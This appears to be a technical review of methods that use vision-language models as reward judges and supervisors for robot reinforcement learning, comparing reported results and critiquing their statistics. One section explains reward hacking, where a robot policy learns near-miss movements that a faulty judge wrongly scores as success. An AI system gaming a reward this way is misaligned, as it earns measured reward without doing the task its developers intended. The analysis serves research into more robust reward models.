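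Luu and colleagues also trained a real arm to pick up a banana and open a drawer, using 100 recorded attempts per task. PLARE had the highest success rate of the methods they compared, over ten trials per task. Because the arm learned from recordings rather than by trial and error, the experiment shows that AI labels can sort useful recordings from poor ones, but not how well the labels would work as the robot's behaviour changes.

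VLP and PLARE both compared their labels with those of a scripted teacher, a program that uses the simulator's true reward to label without error, rather than with labels from real people. Wu and colleagues call it unrealistic to rely on such a teacher, as many preference-learning systems and benchmarks do. Real people would make some mistakes too, so the gap between 70.0% and 78.3% may overstate how much a robot's performance drops when Gemini replaces a person.

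### When the judge can't tell

Two short clips often look alike, especially early in training, when the robot is moving aimlessly in both. In Luu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini labelled 3% of the clip pairs as ties on the drawer task and 36% on the plate-sliding task. Leaving the ties out of training raised the success rate on all four tasks, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues started from RL-VLM-F's prompt and found two other faults. The model's choice could depend on the order of the clips, and it tended to favour the later one. It also mixed up details between clips when it processed both together. Their revised prompt therefore has the model describe each clip separately before comparing them, and lets it abstain when it finds no clear difference.

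An abstention wastes a slow query, so SPEAR trains a small network on the model's past responses to predict which pairs the model can answer. It then scores each pair by multiplying the predicted chance of an answer by how much the reward network would learn from that answer. For example, a pair with a learning value of 0.6 and a 30% chance of an answer scores 0.18, while a pair with a value of 0.4 and an 80% chance scores 0.32, so SPEAR queries the second pair.

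This doesn't help if none of the robot's attempts comes near the task. SPEAR therefore starts training with a reward program written by the VLM, which only has to bring the robot close to the right objects. When the robot stops improving on that reward, SPEAR switches to the reward learned from comparisons.

Across six simulated tasks, SPEAR reached an average success rate of about 88%, compared with 65.3% for RL-VLM-F. The combination mattered in drawer opening, where Text2Reward's program alone gave 17.0%, RL-VLM-F's comparisons alone gave 11.3%, and SPEAR gave 87.0%. Even a judge good enough to recognise progress can be of little use if the robot never makes any. RL-VLM-F had reached 67.4% at drawer opening in Luu and colleagues' experiment, but half of the recordings there already showed the drawer being opened.

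Wu and colleagues also trained a Mobile ALOHA robot on three tasks entirely on real hardware. That experiment is closer to ordinary robot training than PLARE's, because the policy produced the attempts that the VLM compared.

### Asking a person only about the hard cases

If a model is right about most pairs, a person could label just the rest. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called PrefVLM that works this way, and reported that it reduced the number of human labels needed by up to half on five Meta-World tasks. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) developed the system further as ROVED and tested it on eight Meta-World tasks.

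Both systems get their first labels from a fast embedding model, which scores every image in a clip against the instruction and prefers the clip with the higher total. The reward network then provides a second opinion. If it gives the embedding model's choice a probability p, the disagreement is −ln p, and ROVED handles the pair in one of three ways:

- If the disagreement is small, it keeps the label.
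- If the disagreement is above 6.9, which means p is below one in a thousand, it reverses the label.
- If the disagreement is in between, it may send the pair to a more reliable labeller, called the oracle.

Reversing a label assumes that the reward network is right whenever it is very confident. If it is confidently wrong, the reversed label will reinforce the mistake.

ROVED starts with 250 oracle labels. Every 3,000 steps, it labels 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 uncertain ones to the oracle until the budget runs out. The oracle's answers train both the reward network and the embedding model, so the embedding model should need fewer oracle labels over time.

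Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE, an earlier method that gets every label from the oracle. ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many oracle labels on most tasks. It used 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. They based the label limits on the fewest labels PEBBLE needed to succeed more than half of the time, so these reductions apply to reaching a reasonable level of skill and might be different for near-perfect performance.

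An embedding model adapted to one task also helped with a related one. After learning to open a door, for instance, ROVED needed fewer labels to learn to open a drawer. This kind of transfer reduced the number of labels needed by 75% to 90%, in the best case from 25,000 to 2,500. At five seconds per comparison, a person would spend about three and a half hours labelling instead of 35.

These percentages refer to the number of labels, and nobody measured labeling time. The oracle in ROVED can be a person or a large VLM, but Ghosh and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and describe no human participants. People might find the pairs they are asked to label harder than average, since the system selects the ones on which its two models disagree. Halving the number of labels could then save less than half of the work and produce more errors per label.

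A large VLM can also be a slow labeller. In ROVED, each Gemini query took about five seconds, while the embedding model labelled a pair in under 0.009 seconds. Luu and colleagues waited about ten hours for 10,000 comparisons. With Gemini as the oracle, ROVED needed half as many queries as RL-VLM-F for similar or better results.

### General reward models on a real robot

The embedding model in ROVED has to adapt to each new task. Lee and colleagues wanted a reward model that could judge many tasks and many kinds of robot without further training. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 scored examples.

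They then tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. They measured the average distance between each model's score and the correct one on the five-point scale, so a lower number is better.

| Model | Average error, all videos | Average error, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
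| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The RoboArena column is probably the fairer comparison, because human evaluators scored robots' real successes and failures. Most of the other test examples come from successful recordings that Lee and colleagues paired with new instructions or cut short. GPT-5 mini helped to create and check the labels, and the people who later verified every example saw its reasoning. This could favour GPT-5 mini, which ranked above GPT-5 and two later full-size versions. It could also favour the RoboReward models, which learned from labels made in the same way. Both RoboReward models beat all the others in RoboArena too, but fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by only 0.079 there, compared with 0.227 on all videos. The general models in the test date from 2025,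 and newer ones may be better judges.

Accuracy also varied widely between robots. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. A judge's overall score is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular robot.

For the real-robot test, Lee and colleagues started with a policy already trained on recordings of many household tasks. The robot practised each task for 6,000 steps, in attempts of at most 70 steps, so there were at least 86 attempts to judge per task. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the AI judges scored progress from 1 to 5.

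| Source of reward | Moving the monkey onto the towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced about 64% of the improvement that human reward did on the monkey task, and about 88% on the drawer. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and RoboReward led to five fewer successes than human reward on the monkey task and two fewer on the drawer. Chance could explain these gaps, particularly as Lee and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The gap between the two AI judges is much clearer, with 26 successes in 40 trials using RoboReward and 11 using Gemini.

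The person and the models also used different rating scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who gave the feedback. A person who scored progress from 1 to 5 might have trained the robot even faster, or might have been less consistent than one who only had to say yes or no.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was designed for robotics and for estimating progress, and its average error on the benchmark was only about a quarter of a point higher than RoboReward's. Yet on the monkey task, the robot learned to succeed half of the time with rewards from RoboReward and hardly learned at all with rewards from Gemini. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. But an average error doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes, and some are much worse than others for a robot that is only beginning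 to learn.

### Why false positives are costly early on

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a success. Suppose a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and its judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly accepts 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of the 67 rewarded attempts, or about 27%, are real successes.

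In general, if p is the true success rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of counted successes that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The same judge becomes much more trustworthy as the robot improves:

| True success rate | Real successes counted, per 1,000 attempts | Failures counted as successes | Share of counted successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
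| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 99% |

A judge's overall accuracy can hide the problem. When 2% of attempts succeed, this judge is right about 95% of the time, yet most of the rewards it gives are for failed attempts. A judge that rejected every attempt would be 98% accurate, but it would give the robot no rewards to learn from.

Stricter judging helps at this stage. If the judge detected only half of the successes but accepted just 0.5% of failures, it would count ten real successes and about five false ones, so 67% of its rewards would be correct. However, the robot would lose half of its few good examples. Recorded demonstrations reduce the effect of that loss because they provide successes that don't depend on the judge. They also make false successes a smaller share of the examples the robot learns from.

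How often the judge checks for success also matters. HIL-SERL's classifier checks throughout an attempt, while RoboReward gives one score at the end. If a classifier wrongly accepted one image in a thousand, with independent errors, it would accept about 11% of failed attempts that lasted 120 steps. Errors on neighbouring images usually occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the error rate per image still can't be treated as the error rate per attempt.

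### How a policy can exploit a faulty judge

Random mistakes slow learning without changing what the robot should learn. With the judge above, a failure earns 0.05 on average and a success earns 0.90, so succeeding is still the best strategy.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the judge always accepts an attempt in which the gripper closes just in front of the drawer handle, that movement earns 1 every time, more than the 0.90 for opening the drawer. It is also easier to learn, and because it finishes sooner, a discount factor below one makes it more valuable still. The policy will settle on this movement and earn an excellent measured reward without opening the drawer, which researchers call reward hacking.

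Lee and colleagues found mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 that could have this effect. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another attempt, the robot was apparently still holding a toy monkey above the towel, but the model gave it 5 and described the toy being put down. The model gave 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer, because its description of the video ended before the drawer moved.

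In each case, the model identified the objects and the intention correctly but got the outcome wrong. It seems to have filled in what usually happens next. This kind of error would favour attempts that look like the start of a success, which a half-trained policy tends to produce.

Such mistakes may explain why training with Gemini's scores worked so poorly on the monkey task. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often the policy repeated the movements that Gemini had wrongly accepted as successes, and Gemini's rejection of real successes could also have hurt training.

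In a test by Ghosh and colleagues, a judge became less useful as the policy changed. They kept ROVED's embedding model fixed during training, while the reward network continued to learn from that model's labels and the oracle's. The success rate rose at first and then fell. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, because the policy keeps being optimized for a reward that no longer matches the task. But the experiment doesn't show which behavior earned that reward, so the judge may just have become less accurate in unfamiliar situations.

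Updating the embedding model with only the oracle's answers did not stop success from falling later in training. Those answers concerned attempts by an early, unskilled policy. The full system also trains the embedding model to predict which action led from one image to the next. This needs no labels, so the model can keep learning from the robot's newest experience after the oracle's budget has run out. With both kinds of training, performance stayed stable.

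Lee and colleagues addressed this by training the judge on more failures. Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so a model trained mainly on them has few failures to learn from. They turned successes into failures either by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished.

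| Training examples for RoboReward 4B | Average error, all videos | Average error, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, because the training set already contained real failures by the same kind of robot. They mattered for the other robots, whose original recordings showed only successes. An engineer who wants to use a general judge on a new robot would therefore benefit from first collecting some of that robot's failures, including near-misses like the monkey held just above the towel.

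## Does a robot learn from less experience under an AI supervisor?

The AGPS, AutoSERL, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ papers all compare their automated corrections with HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot. Most results favour the automated system. They are good evidence that a machine can do most of the correcting, but weak evidence that the robot then learns from less experience.

| System | Task | Test attempts | Measure | With automated help | HIL-SERL |
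|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGPS | USB insertion | 10 | Time to 100% success | 8 min | Longer |
| AGPS | Knot hanging | 10 | Time to 100% success | 50 min | 0% until minute 42 |
| AutoSERL | USB insertion | 50 | Time to 100% success | 8 min | 6 min |
| AutoSERL | Plug insertion | 50 | Time to 100% success | 8 min | 8 min |
| AutoSERL | Three hanging tasks | 50 each | Total time to 100% success | 93 min | 178 min |
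| AutoSERL | Drawer opening | 50 | Time to 100% success | 45 min | 45 min |
| UniIntervene | Five tasks | 20 each | Average success | 88% | 81% |
| UniIntervene | Five tasks | Measured in training | Human intervention rate | 14.6% | 34.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | Five tasks | 60 each | Average success | 89.67% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | Five tasks | Measured in training | Human intervention rate | 0.77% | 54.03% |

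For towel folding, Chen and colleagues compared AGPS with HIL-ConRFT instead. They first trained the policy on 40 expert recordings. With both methods, the gripper then moved straight to the far corner for a time without picking up the towel. AGPS finished with the higher success rate.

The four papers come from two groups. AGPS and AutoSERL share a laboratory and two authors, and a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore developed both UniIntervene and UniIntervene++. Each group ran the human baseline for its own system. Only AutoSERL has been tested outside its own group, by the Singapore team, which used it as a baseline.

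### What a perfect score proves

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates are compatible with a short test:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If every attempt succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). That gives 72% for 10 successes in 10 attempts, 93% for 50 in 50, and 96% for 100 in 100. AGPS's perfect score on the USB task could therefore come from a policy that fails more than a quarter of the time.

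Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both measured how long training took to reach a perfect score, which adds another source of luck. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts about 8% of the time. If engineers test ten checkpoints of that quality, they have a 55% chance of seeing at least one perfect score. This affects HIL-SERL as much as the automated systems, but it makes small differences in training time hard to trust. Liu and colleagues also reported no repeated training runs for HIL-SERL, so a difference between 8 and 6 minutes could easily be due to chance.

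Deng and colleagues report that UniIntervene improved success by 8.6%, which is the relative increase from 81% to 88%. They ran 100 test attempts per method, but would have needed about 415 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

The *UniIntervene++* comparison is larger, with 269 successes in 300 attempts against 251 for HIL-SERL. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% interval about 0.6 to 11.4), so chance in the test attempts alone probably doesn't explain it. However, the attempts on each task appear to test a single trained policy, so adding more would measure that policy more precisely without showing whether another training run would turn out as well. UniIntervene++ did better than HIL-SERL on all five tasks. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five about one time in 16.

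### How much the baselines change

HIL-SERL's performance on "USB insertion" depends heavily on who runs it and how they set up the task. It reached 100% after 6 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiment but took more than 8 minutes in Chen and colleagues'. In the *UniIntervene++* tests, it reached 90% with roughly the same training budget as UniIntervene++, which trained for 29 minutes.

AutoSERL's results varied even more. Liu and colleagues reported 50 successes in 50 attempts on each of their six tasks, always from the same start, but AutoSERL averaged 73.67% in the *UniIntervene++* tests. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because Liu and colleagues had limited AutoSERL to arm movements, while the ring task also requires the robot to open and close its gripper. Without the ring task, AutoSERL's average would still be only about 79%. Varied starts may explain some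 of the rest. The Singapore team randomised object positions in its June experiments, and if it did so again for *UniIntervene++*, AutoSERL's single recorded path would have matched fewer attempts.

The team's two papers have three tasks in common. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the human intervention rate.

| Task | HIL-SERL, June | HIL-SERL, October | UniIntervene, June | UniIntervene, October |
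|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 60% / 30.2% | 85% / 39.65% | 70% / 15.8% | 73.33% / 15.80% |
| Whiteboard wiping | 85% / 30.5% | 85% / 63.11% | 90% / 10.9% | 90% / 10.90% |
| Towel folding | 85% / 49.8% | 75% / 76.57% | 90% / 24.1% | 80% / 32.30% |

UniIntervene beat HIL-SERL at tube insertion in June but lost to it in October. The two methods tied at 83.67% across all five tasks in the October paper, so UniIntervene's seven-point lead from June did not reappear.

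HIL-SERL's human intervention rate rose on all three tasks and more than doubled on the whiteboard. The operator decides when to step in, so a reported percentage reduction in human intervention depends partly on how readily the operator stepped in during the baseline runs. The reduction here is too large for that to matter much. UniIntervene++'s rate of 0.77% is about 98% lower than even HIL-SERL's lower June average of 34.3%.

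### Did the October paper reuse figures from June?

Two of UniIntervene's intervention rates, 15.8% for the tube and 10.9% for the whiteboard, are the same in both papers. If new training runs could have produced any rate within five percentage points of the old one, the chance of matching it to two decimal places would be about one in a thousand for each task. The later paper is much more likely to have reused the June figures than to have matched them by coincidence.

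One possible innocent explanation is that the team kept its trained policies for these two tasks and tested them again with 60 attempts instead of 20. Success on the tube task could then change from 70% to 73.33% while the intervention rate, which is measured during training, stayed the same. The towel figures did change, so the team probably repeated training for that task.

Reuse would still make the comparison uneven, because it would compare UniIntervene's June training with new HIL-SERL runs in which the operator intervened more. If UniIntervene's two rates had risen in proportion to HIL-SERL's, its average human intervention rate would have been about 22% instead of 18.84%. That is still far below HIL-SERL's 54.03% and far above UniIntervene++'s 0.77%, so the three methods would rank in the same order.

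### What differed besides the supervisor

On the USB task, only AGPS could confine the arm to a small box around the port. The experiment therefore changed both the supervisor and the space the robot had to search, so it can't separate their effects.

AutoSERL's USB experiment suggests how much the size of the workspace could matter. Liu and colleagues limited the arm to 3 centimetres either side of its starting point in each horizontal direction and to about half a degree of rotation. Under those limits, HIL-SERL took 6 minutes with a human supervisor, less than AGPS had needed with an AI one. The starting point was also fixed, which made the task easier still, so this isn't a fair comparison. But we would expect this result if a narrow workspace were the main reason for fast learning.

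The systems had different amounts of experience to draw on before training. AutoSERL used one demonstration and HIL-SERL used 20, a disadvantage that makes AutoSERL's results more impressive. UniIntervene had an advantage, because its supervisor learned from earlier recordings of the robot. Deng and colleagues chose the 120 recovery examples for the memory-card task from 40,742 candidate segments, each eight steps long. If each segment began at a different step, the recordings contained at least 40,742 steps, more than the 32,000 HIL-SERL needed to train its entire memory-card policy.

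A fair count of the robot's experience should include those recordings, at least for the first policy that a new supervisor helps to train. If the supervisor then helps to train more policies for the same task, the recordings could be counted once across all of them.

None of the four papers describes the people who made the corrections, although other studies show that operators' skill and habits matter. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot reached an obstacle. Experts guided the robot away from the point of failure, but non-experts often sent it on unnecessary detours.

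In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. Both were inconsistent, but one much more so. For that operator, 13% of the interventions differed in timing by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds.

Inconsistent corrections may explain HIL-SERL's slow start at knot hanging, as Chen and colleagues argue, but a different operator might have done much better. Without information about who supervised the robot, we can't tell whether the result reflects a weakness of human supervision in general or one operator's difficulty with this task.

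None of the four comparisons clearly reports how many robot steps the learner needed in both the human and automated conditions. The steps on Chen and colleagues' curves are probably network updates rather than robot steps, and Liu and colleagues report minutes. The Singapore team reports final success rates and the share of steps under human control.

These measures can give different results. AGPS pauses the arm during each query, so its advantage could be greater in robot steps than in minutes. A low human intervention rate doesn't mean the robot needed less experience, because a robot could learn with no human help and still take twice as many steps.

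### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would vary the supervisor and the workspace separately. Policies would train with no corrections, corrections from a person, or corrections from an AI supervisor, each in both a wide workspace and the same tight box. If the box speeds up learning, all three kinds of training should be faster in it. If the AI supervisor's corrections help more than a person's, training with the AI supervisor should be fastest in both workspaces.

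All six conditions would use the same robot, learning algorithm, success classifier and 20 demonstrations. The researchers would draw the starting positions at random before the experiment and use the same list throughout. They would count every robot step used to build the AI supervisor.

Eight operators with different levels of experience could each supervise two runs per task, one with the box and one without, in random order. With three tasks, that makes 48 runs under human supervision. The other four conditions would also need eight runs per task each, which adds 96 runs for a total of 144. If each run took an hour, the experiment would need 144 hours of robot time and 48 hours of human supervision.

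The main measure would be how many steps the robot took before its policy succeeded in at least 90% of test attempts without help. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* also counts only unassisted successes and criticises earlier work for including assisted ones. Researchers would test checkpoints at fixed intervals with at least 50 attempts each, then use a fresh set of attempts to confirm the first one that passed. They would also record the minutes of training and the total time people spent watching or steering the robot.

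With eight runs per condition, the experiment could detect only large effects on a single task. If the number of steps typically varied by 25% between runs, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 35% to 40%. Combining the results from the three tasks would make smaller differences detectable. A second laboratory with no stake in any of the systems should then repeat the experiment.

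Researchers could first run a cheaper version of this comparison in simulation. Zhang and colleagues' HIL-RM is a set of four simulated manipulation tasks in which a person can take over during training. Different groups could use it to run the same comparison with their own operators, although success in simulation wouldn't guarantee the same result on a real robot.

### The closest study so far

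*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. Four participants each supervised a simulated robot as it learned to lift an object and to move a can, using six learning methods, for a total of 48 training runs. Every method had the same number of robot steps, 8,000 for lifting and 12,000 for the can, and the robot's starting position varied.

The experiment compared ways of learning from human corrections and had no AI supervisor. The new method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small extra reward for the steps a person controls, which encourages it to explore where people steer it without making it copy their movements closely. A second critic, trained only on the task reward, estimates the value of what comes next. This keeps the extra reward from reinforcing the mistakes that made the person intervene. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while HIL-SERL's approach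 failed to learn either task within the limit.

That failure doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's earlier results, because only one of the twelve policies its developers trained needed fewer than 18,000 steps. A comparison that ends at 12,000 steps shows which method learns fastest at the start, but a slower method might catch up later. A decisive experiment would have to run long enough for most policies to succeed in every condition.

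In a separate study, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervise HIL-SERL's approach on three simulated tasks. The share of corrections in which the person's movement was better than the robot's ranged from about 52% to 70% across participants, so even an experienced operator could give a misleading picture of human supervision if tested alone. The team's own tests of three tasks on a real arm used only one person.

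Whether a program could stand in for the human participants depended on when it intervened. HIL-SERL's approach did better when the program stepped in at random and worse when it reacted to individual bad movements. A third version of the program stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, much as UniIntervene does. With this version, the six methods ranked in the same order as with the human participants, although a person had taken over at only 17.5% of the moments it picked for intervention.

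This third program could let researchers compare learning methods with far fewer resources. But it couldn't serve as the AI supervisor in the decisive experiment, because it gets its value estimates and corrections from policies that have already learned the task.

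## Are human supervisors tired and inconsistent, and are AI supervisors steadier?

Chen and colleagues argue that people tire in long training sessions and vary in skill, and they blame inconsistent corrections for HIL-SERL's slow start at knot hanging. There is good evidence that corrections vary between people and within one person's work. It is harder to tell whether fatigue slows a robot's learning. An AI supervisor doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake every time.

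### Why fatigue is hard to measure

Without details of the operators, the four comparisons with HIL-SERL can't show whether tiredness affected the human results.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

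A robot operator's job resembles this test most closely in the late stages of training. Early in HIL-SERL's memory-card run, the operator steers often and has little chance to lose focus. Near the end, a new attempt still starts about every 17 seconds, but perhaps only one in twenty needs help, so the operator would have a reason to step in about once every six minutes.

Missing one of these moments doesn't always harm learning, because the critic also needs to see some failures. But if the arm is about to hit something, a late reaction can cause expensive damage.

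Operator fatigue is hard to measure during training because the policy changes along with the operator. Interventions usually become rarer and shorter during a run. This could happen because the operator is tired and overlooks mistakes, or because the robot has improved.

Practice also works against the effects of fatigue. *Adaptor* (2026) tested software that assists remote operators, and the operators' control inputs appeared to move closer to expert movements as they gained experience. A supervisor may therefore correct a robot better after an hour than after five minutes, even if they are tired.

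*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied operators' emotional state while they steered a two-armed robot. It used three separate groups of ten people, because anyone who tried all three conditions might have improved through practice alone. One group had no assistance, one had assistance based on geometry, and one had assistance that also responded to their emotional state.

Researchers could test for fatigue using a policy that has stopped learning. Each operator would correct comparable failures after five minutes of supervision and again after 85 minutes. Researchers would repeat the test the next morning, when the operators were practised but rested. If their corrections were worse at 85 minutes than the next morning, fatigue would be a likely cause.

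### How much the choice of person matters

Differences between people are easier to measure. Most earlier studies of live human feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms.

The participants watched software learn three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. Their only role was to rate continuously how well it was doing, by hovering a mouse over a window. The software added these ratings to the game's own reward. After ten minutes, a network trained on each person's ratings took over giving feedback for another ten.

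Before the games, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly, rotating shapes mentally, predicting where a moving ball would go, and recognising a maze from a video.

In the maze games, learners with human feedback had success rates up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm without it. The average across all 50 people was also well above the result without feedback, but the 15 people with the highest test scores trained better learners than the group as a whole.

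The size of this relationship is uncertain because a published copy of the paper gives the correlation between test ranking and the learner's performance as 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1. With 50 people and a standard two-sided test, the reported p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45, so the test scores would account for about a fifth of the variation in results.

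Mental rotation and a related test of fitting shapes together were the best predictors overall. Reaction time mattered in the chasing game, where the situation changes quickly. The software may have contributed to this effect, because GUIDE assumes everyone's ratings arrive one second late in the maze games. If someone takes 1.5 seconds, the software applies their rating to what the learner did half a second after the moment they meant to judge. Measuring each person's delay might reduce the differences between trainers.

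These were simulated games, and ten minutes of feedback is too short to learn much about fatigue, but the results show that the choice of supervisor can affect how well a learner performs. The eight operators in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of simulated robot arms also differed in how often their corrections helped.

GUIDE's feedback network can keep rating for as long as necessary, but it learns to reproduce one person's ratings, including any mistakes that person makes regularly.

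### Where one person's corrections vary

The same operator can be consistent in some parts of a movement and variable in others. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this while a robot learned to plug in a phone charger. The robot used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns images and an instruction into movements. A person took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from. Zhao and colleagues recorded how the person's movement differed from the one the model had proposed.

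The spread of these differences was about three times as large for the most variable of the arm's seven joints as for the most consistent one.

Some of that spread may reflect good judgement. If the charger sits at a different angle in the gripper each time, the last joint needs a different correction each time. A network could partly predict the person's movements from the situation and the model's proposal, which suggests the variation wasn't all noise. To measure inconsistency alone, researchers would have to give an operator the same situation several times, as the video test in *GAINS* did for the timing of interventions.

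BEE uses the spread to decide how closely the policy should follow the person. Its network predicts the human-corrected action h and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the movement. The policy's distance from the person is then

ρ = (1/D) · Σ ((a_i − h_i)/σ_i)²

where a_i is the policy's action in dimension i and D is the number of dimensions. Training looks for actions that the critic values highly while trying to keep ρ below a limit, which was 0.3 for phone charging.

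Suppose σ is 0.1 in one dimension and 0.3 in another. If the policy differs from the person by 0.1 in both, the first difference adds 1 to the sum and the second adds 0.11. The policy therefore stays close to the person where their corrections are consistent, and can differ more where they vary.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same pretrained model, giving each the same amount of robot experience. They ran 60 test attempts per task.

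| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

RLT is a more useful comparison than DSRL, which doesn't use human corrections. RLT uses them but treats every dimension alike. It reached 96.7% at phone charging with about three times as much experience, so poor use of corrections may slow learning without limiting the final result. Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version of RLT because it has no public code.

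The best evidence for BEE's approach is that a version with the same tolerance in every dimension did as well as the full system at phone charging but far worse at hanging the snack packet. When Zhao and colleagues trained the phone-charging policy with DAgger, which simply copies the corrections, its success rate fell from 90.0% to 63.3%.

Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. Two operators can each be consistent and still disagree. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average correction leads into it. BEE would at least predict a large spread in the corrections there, so the policy wouldn't have to follow the average closely.

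### When the controls cause the hesitation

The equipment makes some human corrections uneven. For *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities trained a humanoid robot to erase a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. When the robot was close to failing, a supervisor paused it. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matched their body and hands to the robot's pose as closely as they could before taking control.

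The match is imperfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot is touching. Even highly skilled operators often pulled back a hand or hesitated before fixing the problem. HG-DAgger's policies learned to copy this hesitation, and on both tasks they did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, when progress on the task resumes. Most steps have a reward of −1, but the end of the adaptation stage has a reward of −500. If the recovery takes 60 more steps, its starting point has a value of about −60, while a point 20 steps before the end of adaptation has a value of about −580. The critic therefore learns to assign low values to the operator's hesitation, even though the attempt eventually succeeds.

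The critic also gives more weight to the better outcomes from a given situation. Suppose half of the attempts from a near-miss end with a total reward of −100 and half with −600. The average is −350. With an optimism setting of 0.9, ROVE's formula gives −150, because it weights outcomes above the estimate nine times as heavily as those below it. The estimate therefore stays closer to what a good recovery can achieve, even if a few recoveries are clumsy.

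Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% (9 of 20 attempts) to 80.0% (16 of 20) on the whiteboard, and from 56.7% (17 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30) with the toaster.

The researchers also moved the −500 penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the critic counted the hesitation as part of the recovery. Whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50% with the other settings unchanged. The difference is only three attempts, so it's weak evidence that the exact boundary matters.

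A SpaceMouse controls a single arm more smoothly than a headset controls a humanoid, so ROVE's results probably overstate how much people hesitate in tasks like USB insertion. The controls can also affect safety. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by moving it by hand, using a joystick and making gestures. The researchers considered about 4% of the 168 demonstrations unsafe because repeating them could damage the robot or the task board.

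### How steady an AI supervisor is

An AutoSERL rule always gives the same answer for the same measurements, and UniIntervene's trained networks don't change while the robot practises.

A general vision-language model can be less repeatable. It often chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can make it pick the most probable word every time, or save an answer and reuse it, as AGPS does with its boxes. Both methods make the answers steadier but not more accurate.

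Small changes in the question can also matter, such as the order of the two clips in Wu and colleagues' comparisons.

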